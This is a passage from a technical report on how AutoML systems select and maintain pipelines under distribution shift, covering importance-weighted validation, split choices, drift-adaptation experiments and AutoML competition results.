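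The price is precision, because 100 first-timers now carry 60% of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.444^2 + 100 \times 6^2} \approx 265.$$

The rule assumes that losses vary about equally in both groups. For A, weighting reduces precision by more than the rule predicts, because A's errors are common in the group with the large weights. The weighted estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for an estimate from 1,000 labelled deployment cases. A standard error of 3.2 points is usually small enough to separate pipelines 9.6 points apart, but not pipelines 2 points apart.

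*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in training, where highly variable weights can make the model unstable. One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and weights rescaled to average 1, the validation errors in the example become 12.2% for A and 9.2% for B, and the effective number of cases rises to 714. Both error rates are wrong, but they rank A and B correctly, which is all a search needs to choose between them.

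Importance weighting depends on three conditions.

- **$P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same.** Suppose the new first-timers default for reasons the old ones did not, and B's error on them rises from 12% to 35% while A's stays at 30%. B's deployment error is then 24.2%, worse than A's 20%. The weighted score for B remains 10.4%, so the search still picks B.
- **Deployment inputs are available.** The lender needs a batch of recent applications, though not their outcomes. Before a launch in a new country it may have none.
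- **No deployment inputs fall outside the range of development.** If the file had no first-timers at all, their weight would be 0.6 divided by zero. The returning customers would each get a weight of 0.4, and A's weighted error would come out at 2%, because the formula leaves out the missing group.

A lender also lacks outcomes for the applicants it refused. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed an estimator for data with both covariate shift and outcomes that depend on past decisions. On hospital records, it tracked the true deployment loss more closely than methods that corrected for only one problem.

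With two groups, finding the weights is a matter of counting. With hundreds of columns, someone has to estimate $w(x)$. A method called least-squares importance fitting avoids estimating $P$ and $Q$ separately. It looks for a function $s(x)$ close to $w(x)$ and uses the identity

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_P\left[(s(X)-w(X))^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_P\left[s(X)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_Q\left[s(X)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

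The right-hand side requires only a sample of inputs from development and another from deployment. But Lu and colleagues warn that the ratio is hard to estimate in complex, high-dimensional data and that any error carries over into the next step. Kimura and Hino add that accuracy falls sharply when the two distributions are far apart, which is when a correction matters most. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

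### Weighting inside the search

An AutoML system can use these weights without changing how it searches. It only has to replace the validation loss with a weighted one. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed the score

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T_j} w(x)\,\ell\left(f_{-j}(x),y\right),$$

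where $T_j$ is the $j$-th part of the data and $f_{-j}$ is the pipeline fitted on the other parts. They proved that if each part is a single row, the expected score equals the deployment loss of a pipeline trained on one row fewer. The proof works for any loss and any model, but it assumes that the weights are known.

Their toy regression shows how large selection error can be. They fitted a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centered at 1 and test inputs centered at 2, and used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training rows. Over 1,000 runs, the settings chosen by ordinary cross-validation had an average test error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for weighted cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choices.

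The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues classified brain signals from five people, using training and test data from different recording sessions. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on 3 of 14 datasets and tied on the other 11. They also caution that an unbiased score does not guarantee good selection, because the score also has variance.

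*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* argues that weighting is still useful when a model is flexible enough to fit the true relation everywhere, though some critics consider it unnecessary in that case. Someone still has to choose how flexible the model should be, because an overly complex one has too much variance. People usually choose by cross-validation, and the unweighted score is biased under covariate shift. This argument is especially strong for AutoML, which makes many such choices by validation score.

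Sugiyama and colleagues note that the weights $Q(y)/P(y)$ correct for label shift in the same way. If half of the borrowers in the development data defaulted but only one in ten real applicants does, each defaulted loan gets a weight of 0.2 and each repaid loan a weight of 1.8. To calculate these weights, the lender needs to know the real default rate.

Importance-weighted validation is still in use. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that approximate physical simulations, uses it to choose settings when deployment outcomes are missing. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) instead scores each setting by its estimated influence on the deployment loss. In a test on images with an imbalanced training set, this method found better settings than standard Bayesian optimization.

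### Searching with several sources

A hospital that wants a model for its own patients may have outcomes only from other hospitals, some with similar patients and some with very different ones. Nomura and Saito (2021), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization under Multi-Source Covariate Shift*, adapted importance weighting to this situation. For a candidate setting $\lambda$, they estimate the loss at the new hospital as

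$$\hat R_Q(\lambda) = \sum_{j} a_j \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} w_j(x_{ij})\,\ell\left(f_\lambda(x_{ij}),y_{ij}\right), \qquad \sum_j a_j n_j = 1,$$

where $j$ runs over the source hospitals, $n_j$ is the number of validation rows from hospital $j$, and $w_j$ is the density ratio between the new hospital and hospital $j$. Any non-negative $a_j$ that satisfy the constraint give an unbiased estimate, so Nomura and Saito choose the ones with the smallest variance. If $D_j$ is the variance of a single weighted loss from hospital $j$, the best $a_j$ is proportional to $1/D_j$.

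They illustrate this with one row from each of two sources, where $D_1 = 252.81$ for the source unlike the target and $D_2 = 4.27$ for the similar one. Equal shares give the estimate a variance of (252.81 + 4.27)/4 = 64.27. The optimal shares, 1.7% and 98.3%, reduce the variance to about 4.2. Dropping the dissimilar source would give 4.27, so nearly all the reduction comes from ignoring that source.

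The paper's guarantee concerns the selection error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_Q(\hat\lambda) - R_Q(\lambda^*) \le s_B + \sqrt{\frac{2V(\hat\lambda)}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\left(V(\lambda^*) + V(\tilde\lambda)\right)}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen setting, $\lambda^*$ is the best one for the new hospital, and $\tilde\lambda$ is the one with the lowest estimated loss. $V$ is the variance of the estimate at each setting, and $s_B$ is how far the search is from the minimum of the estimated loss after $B$ trials. The right-hand side shrinks to zero with more data and trials. The proof treats $\hat\lambda$ as fixed in advance, but the search picks it using the same noisy scores, so the bound is probably too optimistic for a long search.

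In their experiments on real data, Nomura and Saito treated each patient as a separate source. One dataset has voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, and the other has blood samples from 30 transplant patients. In each, they picked one patient as the target and tuned the settings over 50 trials without using that patient's outcomes. For every method, they then trained the final model on 70% of the target patient's labelled data and tested it on the rest, so differences in the results come from the choice of settings.

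| How the search scored settings | Parkinson's (mean absolute error) | Transplant (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients pooled, no weights | 1.103 | 0.0212 |
| Importance weights, equal shares per row | 1.083 | 0.0214 |
| Importance weights, minimum variance | 0.405 | 0.0179 |
| Target patient's own outcomes | 0.069 | 0.0158 |

On the Parkinson's data, settings chosen on the pooled patients gave 16 times the error of settings chosen on the target patient. Plain importance weighting hardly helped. The minimum-variance version removed most of the difference, but its error was still about six times that of settings chosen using the target's own outcomes. It also barely beat an older method that chooses settings that work well on average across sources (0.415, with standard errors of about 0.17 for both).

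The setup probably accounts for part of the effect's size. The model was a support vector machine on unscaled inputs, and its two settings each ranged over eight orders of magnitude, so a bad choice could greatly worsen performance. On the transplant data, the differences are within the standard errors. Nomura and Saito acknowledge that their experiments are small and that $P(Y \mid X)$ may differ between sources in practice.

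### Choosing the validation split

Weighting requires inputs from deployment. A user who has none can still choose which development rows to hold out for validation, and that choice determines which kinds of shift can affect the validation score.

| Split | Validation rows | Shift that affects the score | Shift that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Same periods and sites as the training rows | None, apart from chance differences | Any difference between the file and deployment |
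| Time-ordered | A later period | Drift already under way | A change that begins after the file ends |
| By site | A hospital, branch or country absent from training | Differences among the known sites | Anything peculiar to the new site |

In the two-group example, a site split might treat each group as a site and give both equal weight. If the error rates stayed the same when the group being tested was left out of the training data, A's average error would be 17.5% and B's 10%, so the search would return B. In practice, both averages would probably rise. The user does not need to know the future mix of customers to use this split, but has to suspect that the mix might change.

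*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from academic benchmarks for tabular models. It found 53 sound datasets whose data may drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split. The researchers assembled eight industrial datasets with dates, including one on loan defaults, and tuned and compared many models on them. The models ranked differently under time-ordered splits than under random ones, and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead. A user who picks a model family from a leaderboard with random splits can therefore choose the wrong one before the search starts.

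Random validation splits can produce better models than validating on the most recent rows, which would seem the logical choice for a search. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the later test data in the TabReD datasets fixed and changed only how they divided the earlier rows. Models from random splits performed 2.17% better on average than those from the usual time-ordered split.

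A random split does better than a time-based split largely because the time-based split holds back the newest rows for validation, which removes them from training. When Cai and Ye kept the validation and test sets the same but moved the training rows closer to the test period, performance improved by 1.62%. Bringing the time gap between training and validation closer to the gap between training and test, with the same training rows, added 0.59%. The random split lets the model learn from more recent data, which can outweigh worse validation, so its advantage doesn't show that its validation scores are more accurate.

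Random splitting also made results far less stable, raising the standard deviation by 154% on average. Cai and Ye propose training on the newest rows and validating on older ones that are about as far in time from the training rows as the deployment data is. This gave an average gain of 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. The method relies on data drifting at a similar rate forward and backward in time, so it would work badly for a lender whose data ends just before a recession.

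### Making the two parts alike

Other work tries to make the training and test sets as similar as possible. In *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train–Test Splitting Methods*, Tan and Grellois (2026) compared six ways of splitting 15 public datasets into 70% training and 30% test rows. They ran PyCaret, an AutoML library, on each split to compare eight types of model and tune the best one.

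Their own method starts from a split with equal class proportions and swaps rows between the parts whenever a swap makes the parts more alike. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions rather than one column at a time. On their similarity scale from 0 to 100%, the method averaged 89.0% and random splitting averaged 78.9%. Two geometric methods, which deliberately put unusual rows into the training part, scored below 10%.

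The average F1 score was 0.874 with the new method and 0.860 with random splitting. Tan and Grellois scored each pipeline on the test set from its own split, so the higher score may come from a better pipeline or from an easier test. To find out which split gives the most accurate estimate, they would have needed to measure every pipeline's true performance on a further set of data.

They argue that similarity matters most on difficult datasets, which they define as those where random splitting gave an F1 below 0.85. All five alternatives beat random splitting on average on these datasets, and all five did worse than random splitting on the rest. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because they used only one random seed. Some datasets were classed as difficult partly because of an unlucky random split, and almost any other split would look better on them.

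The similarity scale can also make chance differences look serious. It equals $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the standardized MMD from a test that reshuffles the rows between the parts. A dataset with 253,680 rows scored only 28.7% after a split that preserved class proportions. That score means $z$ was about 1.25, which is not unusual for two samples from the same distribution.

Similar parts still help when $P = Q$ and the dataset is small, because they reduce the risk that all the unusual cases end up in one part. But the method doesn't make the validation data any more like the deployment data, and it can hide a shift that is already visible in the file. Suppose the lender's file covers three years with equal numbers of applicants, and first-timers made up 5%, 10% and 15% of them in successive years. A homogeneous split puts about 10% in each part, and A wins by 7.5% to 8.4%. A split that validates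 on the third year gives 8.75% for A and 8.6% for B, so it narrowly selects B, which will do better than A if the trend continues.

### Does automation itself add risk?

The main argument that automated search makes the problem worse is that software tries many more candidates than a person would. A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose the candidates' quality in validation and in deployment is jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If the candidate with the best validation score out of $K$ is on average $m_K$ standard deviations above the mean in validation, it is on average $\rho\,m_K$ standard deviations above the mean in deployment.

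| Candidates tried | Validation | Deployment, $\rho = 0.7$ | Deployment, $\rho = 0$ | Deployment, $\rho = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0 | −0.32 |

If pipelines' validation and deployment scores have a correlation of 0.7, a longer search still finds a better pipeline for deployment. But the validation score becomes more misleading, because the amount by which it exceeds the deployment score grows from 0.46 to 0.97 standard deviations. A longer search makes the deployed pipeline worse only if the correlation is negative. Noise in a small validation set also lowers the correlation. Adding validation rows reduces this noise but doesn't correct for distribution shift. LLM agents that write pipelines also have a gap between validation and test scores.

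The experiments by Nagarsekar and colleagues roughly fit this picture. They compared random search with two guided methods, which use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next. On the protein task where the rankings had a correlation of −0.10, random search found networks whose predictions had a correlation of 0.336 with the true values in deployment, compared with 0.300 and 0.311 for the guided methods. These differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions, so they don't show that guided search does harm, but they suggest that more sophisticated optimization brings no benefit when validation scores rank the candidates wrongly.

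A second argument is that automation can reduce human review. An analyst who looks at A's results by group may notice the 30% error on first-timers and ask the marketing department about its plans. If an AutoML system reports only the average error, its user has no reason to ask. Users without training in statistics may also accept a default random split where an expert would have split the data by date. Both points are plausible, but they concern how people use the software, and an AutoML system could report errors by group and prompt for a date column.

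However, a person who compares A and B by the same average error will also choose A. Experts often work this way, as shown by the credit-scoring studies that mix loans from different periods. Rubachev and colleagues found that researchers use random splits even on datasets with strong time dependence, such as electricity prices and flight delays. They also found leaked information in 11 of the 100 benchmark datasets that specialists had been using to compare models.

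Automation also makes some remedies easier. Once someone supplies weights or a time-ordered split, the software applies them to every candidate in the same way, and it can easily repeat the search on newer data after drift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recounts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that, with a consistent selection procedure, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialized algorithms for making models work in new settings. The method of selecting a model can thus matter more than the starting algorithm, whether or not software does the selecting.

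None of these studies measured the effect of automation itself. To do that, researchers would have to give data scientists and an AutoML system the same development data and score both sets of pipelines on later data. The results support only the narrower claim that choosing a pipeline by an unsuitable validation score causes selection error, whether a person or software makes the choice.

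## How do AutoML systems perform on drifting or unseen data in controlled tests?

A lender whose pipeline has started to fail can rarely prove that drift is to blame, because the economy, the applicants and the records may all have changed at once. Researchers can get a clearer answer by generating the data themselves and changing one thing at a known moment. Celik and Vanschoren did this with three open-source AutoML systems that search in different ways:

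- Auto-sklearn uses Bayesian optimization, a search guided by a statistical model, as Auto-WEKA does.
- H2O AutoML tries models at random and then stacks the best ones, which means that a further model, linear by default, learns how to combine their predictions.
- GAMA evolves its pipelines by genetic programming.

Such systems often perform about equally well on data that stays the same. Celik and Vanschoren found that they respond very differently to drift.

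### The data streams

A data stream is a table whose rows arrive in a fixed order. Four of the 19 streams in the study contain real records: flight delays (539,383 rows), electricity prices (45,312), film plots to label as drama or not (120,919), and sensor readings from moving vehicles (98,528).

Celik and Vanschoren generated the other 15 streams, each with 500,000 rows. In the abrupt streams, the rule that assigns outcomes to inputs changes at row 250,000, which is a concept shift. In the gradual streams, the rule changes slowly over 100,000 rows. The mixed streams have a gradual change, then an abrupt one, then another gradual one.

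For example, a generator might draw two numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 10 and label a row positive if they add up to 7 or less. If the limit then moves to 9.5, the correct label changes for about 21% of rows. The abrupt streams have 10% label noise, so a perfect model is right 90% of the time. A model that had learned the old rule perfectly would drop from 90% to about 73.5% accuracy after the change.

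### How the systems adapted

Most of the experiments followed the same loop, with batches of 1,000 rows:

1. The AutoML system searches for up to an hour on the first batch and returns a pipeline, often an ensemble of several.
2. The pipeline predicts the outcomes in the next batch.
3. The researchers reveal the true outcomes and record the accuracy.
4. A drift detector checks whether errors have become more frequent.
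5. If it raises an alarm, the system updates the pipeline using the latest three batches, and the loop returns to step 2.

The detector, called EDDM, measures how many rows lie between one error and the next. If the average distance is $p_i$ and its standard deviation is $s_i$, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\frac{p_i + 2s_i}{p_{\max} + 2s_{\max}} < 0.95,$$

where the denominator is the highest value the sum has reached so far. This is a sensitive test. If errors occur independently in 10% of rows, the sum is about 29. An increase in the error rate to about 10.5% brings it down by 5%, which is enough for an alarm. A batch of 1,000 rows has only about 100 errors, so a sum calculated on one batch can vary by more than 5% through chance alone.

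Celik and Vanschoren compared five ways of adapting with a baseline that does nothing.

| Strategy | What the system does | When this should work |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and increment | After an alarm, it keeps the pipeline and continues training its models on the recent rows, without discarding what they learned before | Old data are still partly relevant |
| Detect and retrain | After an alarm, it keeps the pipeline's steps and settings but fits them again from scratch on the recent rows | The design is still good, but the parameters are out of date |
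| Detect and warm-start | After an alarm, it searches again, starting from the best pipelines of the previous search | The new best design resembles the old one |
| Detect and restart | After an alarm, it searches again from scratch | The old design is no longer a useful guide |
| Periodic restart | It ignores the detector and searches again from scratch after every batch of about 20,000 rows | Drift is slow enough for a fixed schedule |
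| Train once | It never changes the first pipeline | Nothing important changes |

The detect-and-increment strategy needs models that can continue training, so its search covered only random forests and gradient boosting. Periodic restart used larger batches to save computing time. On a generated stream, running a one-hour search after every batch would take 500 hours with batches of 1,000 rows, compared with 25 hours with batches of 20,000. But the larger batches also make it impossible to tell how much of any difference between periodic restart and the other strategies is due to the detector.

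The paper defines its detect-and-retrain strategy as keeping the original pipeline, but its later analysis describes the strategy as regularly re-optimizing the pipeline and finding new ones. Its results therefore cannot show whether fitting an old design to new data is as good as searching for a new one.

### Results after abrupt drift

The table shows whether each system regained its accuracy after the largest abrupt change. It leaves out detect and retrain.

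| Strategy | GAMA | Auto-sklearn | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once | No | No | No |
| Detect and increment | Partly | No | No |
| Detect and warm-start | Yes, quickly | No | Yes |
| Detect and restart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Periodic restart | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the train-once strategy, accuracy collapsed when the rule linking inputs to labels changed, and it never recovered. Nothing else had changed, so concept shift must have caused this silent failure.

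Models built without AutoML also lose accuracy under drift. In *AutoML*, a short doctoral paper, Poenaru-Olaru (2021) trained four ordinary classifiers on the first part of a synthetic data stream and did not update them. After an abrupt drift, accuracy fell by up to about 10%. Any fixed model that has learned the old relationship between inputs and labels will make mistakes when that relationship changes, whether a person or an automated search chose the model.

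Detect and increment probably failed because the old models kept their influence. If a forest has 100 trees that learned the old rule and gains 50 that learned the new one, the old trees can still outvote the new ones.

Warm-starting helped GAMA but not Auto-sklearn. Celik and Vanschoren think the old pipelines made Auto-sklearn's statistical model worse at predicting which settings were promising, while GAMA could evolve similar pipelines into better ones. This is plausible, since Auto-sklearn recovered when it searched from scratch, but they did not test it separately.

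With GAMA, accuracy fell further after large changes than after small ones but recovered in less time, probably because the detector flagged large changes sooner.

The length of the window also slows recovery. Row 250,000 is the last row of a batch, so if the alarm comes after the first batch under the new rule, the system updates the pipeline on the latest three batches, two of which follow the old rule. It needs another alarm, at least two batches later, to train only on data that follows the new rule.

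### Why H2O did not recover

H2O failed even when it searched from scratch after the drift detector raised an alarm. Celik and Vanschoren checked whether the detector was at fault and found that it always raised an alarm after the abrupt change. On a mixed stream, they also replaced the detector with five preset alarms, which made little difference to how H2O's strategies compared.

They suspect the problem is the linear model that H2O uses for stacking, which may overfit the predictions of the updated models. They suggest trying gradient boosting instead, but did not test it.

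One detail of the experiment supports their suspicion about stacking. H2O cannot start a random search from earlier pipelines, so for detect and warm-start they ran a new random search and combined the best new and old pipelines by voting. This was the only H2O strategy that used voting, and the only one that recovered. But detect and increment also used the linear stacking model, and that strategy worked well for H2O when drift was gradual. If stacking is the cause, it must do harm only in some conditions.

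H2O's result shows that rerunning AutoML on recent data does not guarantee that performance will recover. Users who schedule reruns still need to check that the new pipeline is better than the old one.

### Gradual drift and real data

Under gradual drift, detect and increment worked quite well for all three systems, presumably because a model trained on slightly older data is still mostly accurate. Detect and restart worked for GAMA and Auto-sklearn but not for H2O. Periodic restart did worse because the relationship between inputs and labels had changed again before the next search. Under mixed drift, detect and restart did best overall. The gradual changes repeatedly triggered the detector, so the systems were already updating often when the abrupt change came.

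The real streams gave less clear results. On the flight data, which drift often, searching again generally worked well for GAMA and Auto-sklearn, and the detect-and-increment strategy did worse. On the vehicle data, the detector found little drift and the strategies scored about the same.

On the electricity data, the detector raised an alarm after almost every batch, and searching again often made Auto-sklearn and H2O worse. Celik and Vanschoren attribute this to the small size of the dataset. However, the window limited every update to 3,000 rows on all the streams, so the total number of rows does not obviously explain the result. Frequent false alarms could also have triggered searches on small samples that replaced good pipelines with worse ones.

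The study also included methods designed for data streams. One of these, Blast, keeps several different models and predicts with whichever was most accurate on the previous window. Its accuracy hardly fell after the abrupt change, and it ended only slightly behind the AutoML systems that recovered. It was the best method on the electricity data, where successive outcomes tend to be alike, but the AutoML systems beat it on the vehicle data. A lender might therefore get much of the benefit of repeated searches by keeping a few varied models and switching between them.

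Celik and Vanschoren varied the search time limit for detect and restart from one minute to one hour, and most systems lost little accuracy with the shorter limits. The limit mattered more for the film and vehicle data, which have many more columns.

### Limits of the experiment

The loop provides every outcome as soon as the pipeline has made its predictions. Poenaru-Olaru points out that error-based detectors rely on this, whereas detectors that compare input distributions don't need outcomes. In lending, an error-based detector couldn't raise an alarm until borrowers had defaulted. The latest three batches with known outcomes would be just as old, so a new search could produce a pipeline suited to conditions that had already passed.

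Most of the drift was also synthetic. In the real streams, nobody knows exactly when the distribution changed or whether a dip in accuracy has another cause. The generated streams have only 3 or 10 numeric columns and do not include renamed columns, new categories or sudden gaps. They test concept shift well but provide little evidence about execution failures or preprocessing faults in real pipelines.

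The software dates from about 2020, and later versions may behave differently. This matters most for H2O, whose failure may come from one default setting.

### Searching among models that keep learning

Auto-sklearn, H2O and GAMA normally search among models that learn from a complete table. Celik, Singh and Vanschoren (2022), in *Online AutoML*, built a version of GAMA that searches among online learners, which update themselves after every row. The search also covers preprocessing steps such as scaling. At time $t$, the best pipeline is

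$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*},t} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{online}},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D_{t-1},\, D_{t}\right),$$

where $D_{t-1}$ is the previous batch, used for training, and $D_t$ is the current one, used for scoring. Unlike cross-validation on a shuffled table, this favors pipelines that cope with the latest change. But the batch that the pipeline has to predict next, $D_{t+1}$, is still absent from the formula.

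The system starts with a 10-minute search on 5,000 rows. Afterwards, it searches again on the latest 5,000 rows whenever EDDM raises an alarm, or after 50,000 rows without a new search in case the detector has missed something. Celik and colleagues tried three rules for what to do with the result:

- Basic always replaces the old pipeline with the new one.
- Ensemble keeps several earlier pipelines and lets them vote. The new pipeline takes over only if it beats the vote on the latest 5,000 rows.
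- Model Store also keeps earlier pipelines, but compares them one by one with the new pipeline and uses the best.

The tests compared these methods with two online learners on default settings and with ChaCha, an earlier system that tunes one online algorithm at a time. They used six data streams, three real and three generated. Ensemble was best on the flight data and tied with ChaCha on the vehicle data. Its accuracy hardly fell on the stream with abrupt drift, although an untuned decision tree that adapts its branches did about as well. ChaCha won on the stream with gradual drift. Model Store did well on the electricity data, perhaps because old conditions return there and make an old pipeline useful again.

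Basic, which discards the old pipeline after every search, generally did worse than the versions that kept old pipelines. So always switching to the newest pipeline is itself risky, as the electricity results in the earlier study also suggest.

Celik and colleagues also used the mixed stream to test whether new searches were necessary. They kept the first pipeline, an adaptive random forest, and let it learn from each new row without searching again. It fell behind the full system as the data drifted, but its performance dropped less at the abrupt change than that of the pipeline Basic was using. This baseline is much stronger than train once, because the forest replaces its own outdated trees. The result suggests that redesigning a pipeline can help even when its model already adapts, but it comes from a single stream.

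The comparison with online learners favors the AutoML system in two ways. The online learners kept their default settings, and Celik and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved them. The online learners also needed no search time. The public streams required little preprocessing, so the experiments could not show whether searching over preprocessing steps helps after drift.

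### Work from 2025

*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey of ways to handle drift, still cites Celik and Vanschoren's strategies when discussing AutoML. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proposes setting a drift detector's alarm threshold automatically, whereas EDDM fixes it at 0.95. The paper tests this method on single classifiers and an ensemble of five neural networks, and does not search for new pipelines.

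*Continuous Prompts* (2025) applies the idea of detecting drift and searching again to pipelines of language models that process a stream of text, such as stock news. The system measures the accuracy and speed of different plans before deployment. After a drift alarm, it remeasures only the steps that have changed, then optimizes the plan within a limited budget. The drift experiment compares it with a fixed plan.

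A separate experiment in the same paper replays the stock news at 5 to 200 items per second. Fixed plans fall behind early as the rate rises. This failure comes from the amount of data rather than its distribution.

### The NeurIPS 2018 challenge

A 2018 competition at the NeurIPS conference tested whether programs could handle drift in much larger datasets without human help. *AutoML @ NeurIPS 2018 challenge* (Escalante, Tu and colleagues, 2019) describes ten datasets from business applications such as online advertising and recommendation, each in time order. Competitors could practice on five for about three months. The organizers then ran each competitor's last program on the other five, which were private.

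Each dataset was divided into blocks. A program trained on the first block, for which it had the outcomes, and predicted the outcomes for the second. It then received the second block's outcomes, could update its model, and predicted the third, and so on. The score was the average AUC over all blocks. Each program ran on a machine with 16 GB of memory and had a time limit for each dataset. Programs that exceeded the time limit were disqualified.

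The final ranking included 63 of the 103 programs considered. The other 40 included invalid entries and programs that failed on the private data, so at most 39% failed to run. Five of the ten best teams in the practice phase had programs that failed.

| Team | Place in practice phase | Place in final |
|---|---|---|
| deepsmart | 1 | Failed |
| HANLAB | 2 | Failed |
| Fong | 3 | Failed |
| Ml-Intelligence | 4 | 4 |
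| QQSong | 5 (tied) | Failed |
| tnguyen | 5 (tied) | Failed |
| autodidact.ai | 7 | 1 |
| Meta_Learners | 8 | 2 |
| linc326 | 9 | 5 |
| GrandMasters | 10 | 3 |

The five teams whose programs ran took the top five places in the final, so good predictions in the practice phase carried over to the private data as long as the program finished. Escalante and colleagues suspect some overfitting to the practice leaderboard because autodidact.ai overtook Ml-Intelligence, but these changes in rank are small compared with the loss of the first three teams.

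The failures occurred during execution, and most involved exceeding the available resources. When the organizers reproduced the errors, some programs finished successfully but used far more resources than the rules allowed. In their slides *ChaLearn AutoML challenges*, Escalante and Guyon (2019) also name the size of the data as the main difficulty and mention several top competitors whose programs exceeded the limits.

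Memory could easily run out. The practice dataset with the most columns had about 10 million rows and 82 columns, which take up 6.6 GB at eight bytes per cell. A program that made one extra copy during preprocessing would have less than 3 GB left. Encoding the categorical variables as additional columns could use that up before training began.

These failures are not evidence of distribution shift. Escalante and colleagues describe the private datasets as very similar to the practice ones, and a program can run out of memory without any shift. A private column with more categories than expected could have pushed a program over its limit. But the organizers kept details of the private data secret for a later competition, so readers can't tell from the published results whether this happened.

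The results also do not show how much accuracy the competitors lost to drift, because the organizers published ranks instead of scores for the private data and did not run a version of each program that never updated. Celik and Vanschoren cite the challenge as evidence that AutoML approaches of the time could not adapt to drift quickly enough, but the ranking mainly compares programs designed by hand. Most competitors used boosted decision trees without tuning their hyperparameters. Escalante and colleagues suggest that they may have avoided automated search because the datasets were too large for methods such as Auto-sklearn within the time limit.

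### New tasks and shifts within a task

Other competitions have tested AutoML on unseen data, but in most of them the unseen data are new tasks. For example, a system that has worked on loans might next receive a table of fraud cases with known outcomes, so it can search again and fit a new pipeline. In a shift within one task, a lender applies its finished loan pipeline to applicants from a recession, whose outcomes are not yet known.

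Write $S(D)$ for the pipeline that system $S$ builds from a labelled dataset $D$. The two tests measure different losses:

$$\text{new task: } R_{P'}(S(D')),\ D' \sim P' \qquad\qquad \text{shift: } R_{Q}(S(D)),\ D \sim P.$$

On a new task, the pipeline learns from and runs on data from the same distribution, $P'$. Under shift, it learns from one distribution, $P$, and runs on another, $Q$. A system can therefore do well on hundreds of new tasks and still produce pipelines that fail as soon as the data drift.

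Guyon, Sun-Hosoya and colleagues (2019) explain in *Analysis of the AutoML Challenge Series 2015–2018* that the first ChaLearn AutoML competition, held in 2015 and 2016 before the NeurIPS challenge, deliberately used the same distribution for training, validation and test data. It had 30 datasets in six rounds. In most rounds, the organizers first ran each program on new datasets without human help, usually for 20 minutes per dataset. Competitors could then work on the same datasets by hand for several months.

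In round 3, only one competitor provided a working program for the unattended test. The round introduced large sparse datasets, and many programs tried to convert them to dense form. One dataset had 45,400 training rows and 301,561 columns, which would take about 110 GB as a dense table, but the machines had only 24 GB. The practice round had also included sparse data, but in smaller tables.

The winning average score in round 3's unattended test was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When competitors could adjust their methods and use more computing power, the best score rose to 0.81. Both phases used the same data, so the low scores reflect software that could not handle the tables' format and size.

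In the other rounds, scores after manual work were 15% to 35% higher than in the unattended tests, but this gap doesn't measure distribution shift. Guyon and colleagues note that competitors had both human judgment and extra computing power in the manual phase, so the gap doesn't measure the value of either one alone.

In the follow-up competition of 2018, the winning team, AAD Freiburg, averaged 0.74 on the practice datasets and 0.43 on the final ones. These scores come from different prediction problems, so the drop alone doesn't show that performance deteriorated. Some of the final datasets had very rare outcomes, as few as one case in a thousand, along with many categories and missing values. A pipeline for a hard task can score 0.43 and still be close to the best possible. To find out whether shift had lowered the score, the organizers would have needed to compare earlier and later data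 from the same task. This might have been possible, because the rows of all but one of the final datasets were in time order.

New tasks don't always cause failures. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with images, video, speech, text and tables. After four months of practice on five datasets, each team submitted one final program, which had 20 minutes for each of ten new datasets. The top two teams' programs completed all ten without a code failure and did significantly better than the baseline methods. One of the new text datasets had 2.6 million training examples, about 60 times as many as the largest dataset in the practice phase.

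Their success depended partly on knowing what kinds of data to expect. The top nine teams all wrote separate code for images, video, speech, text and tables, and each program chose which code to run based on the type of data. Liu and colleagues expect these programs to fail on types the code doesn't cover, such as data from other kinds of sensor.

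## What has been found when AutoML is used on real problems?

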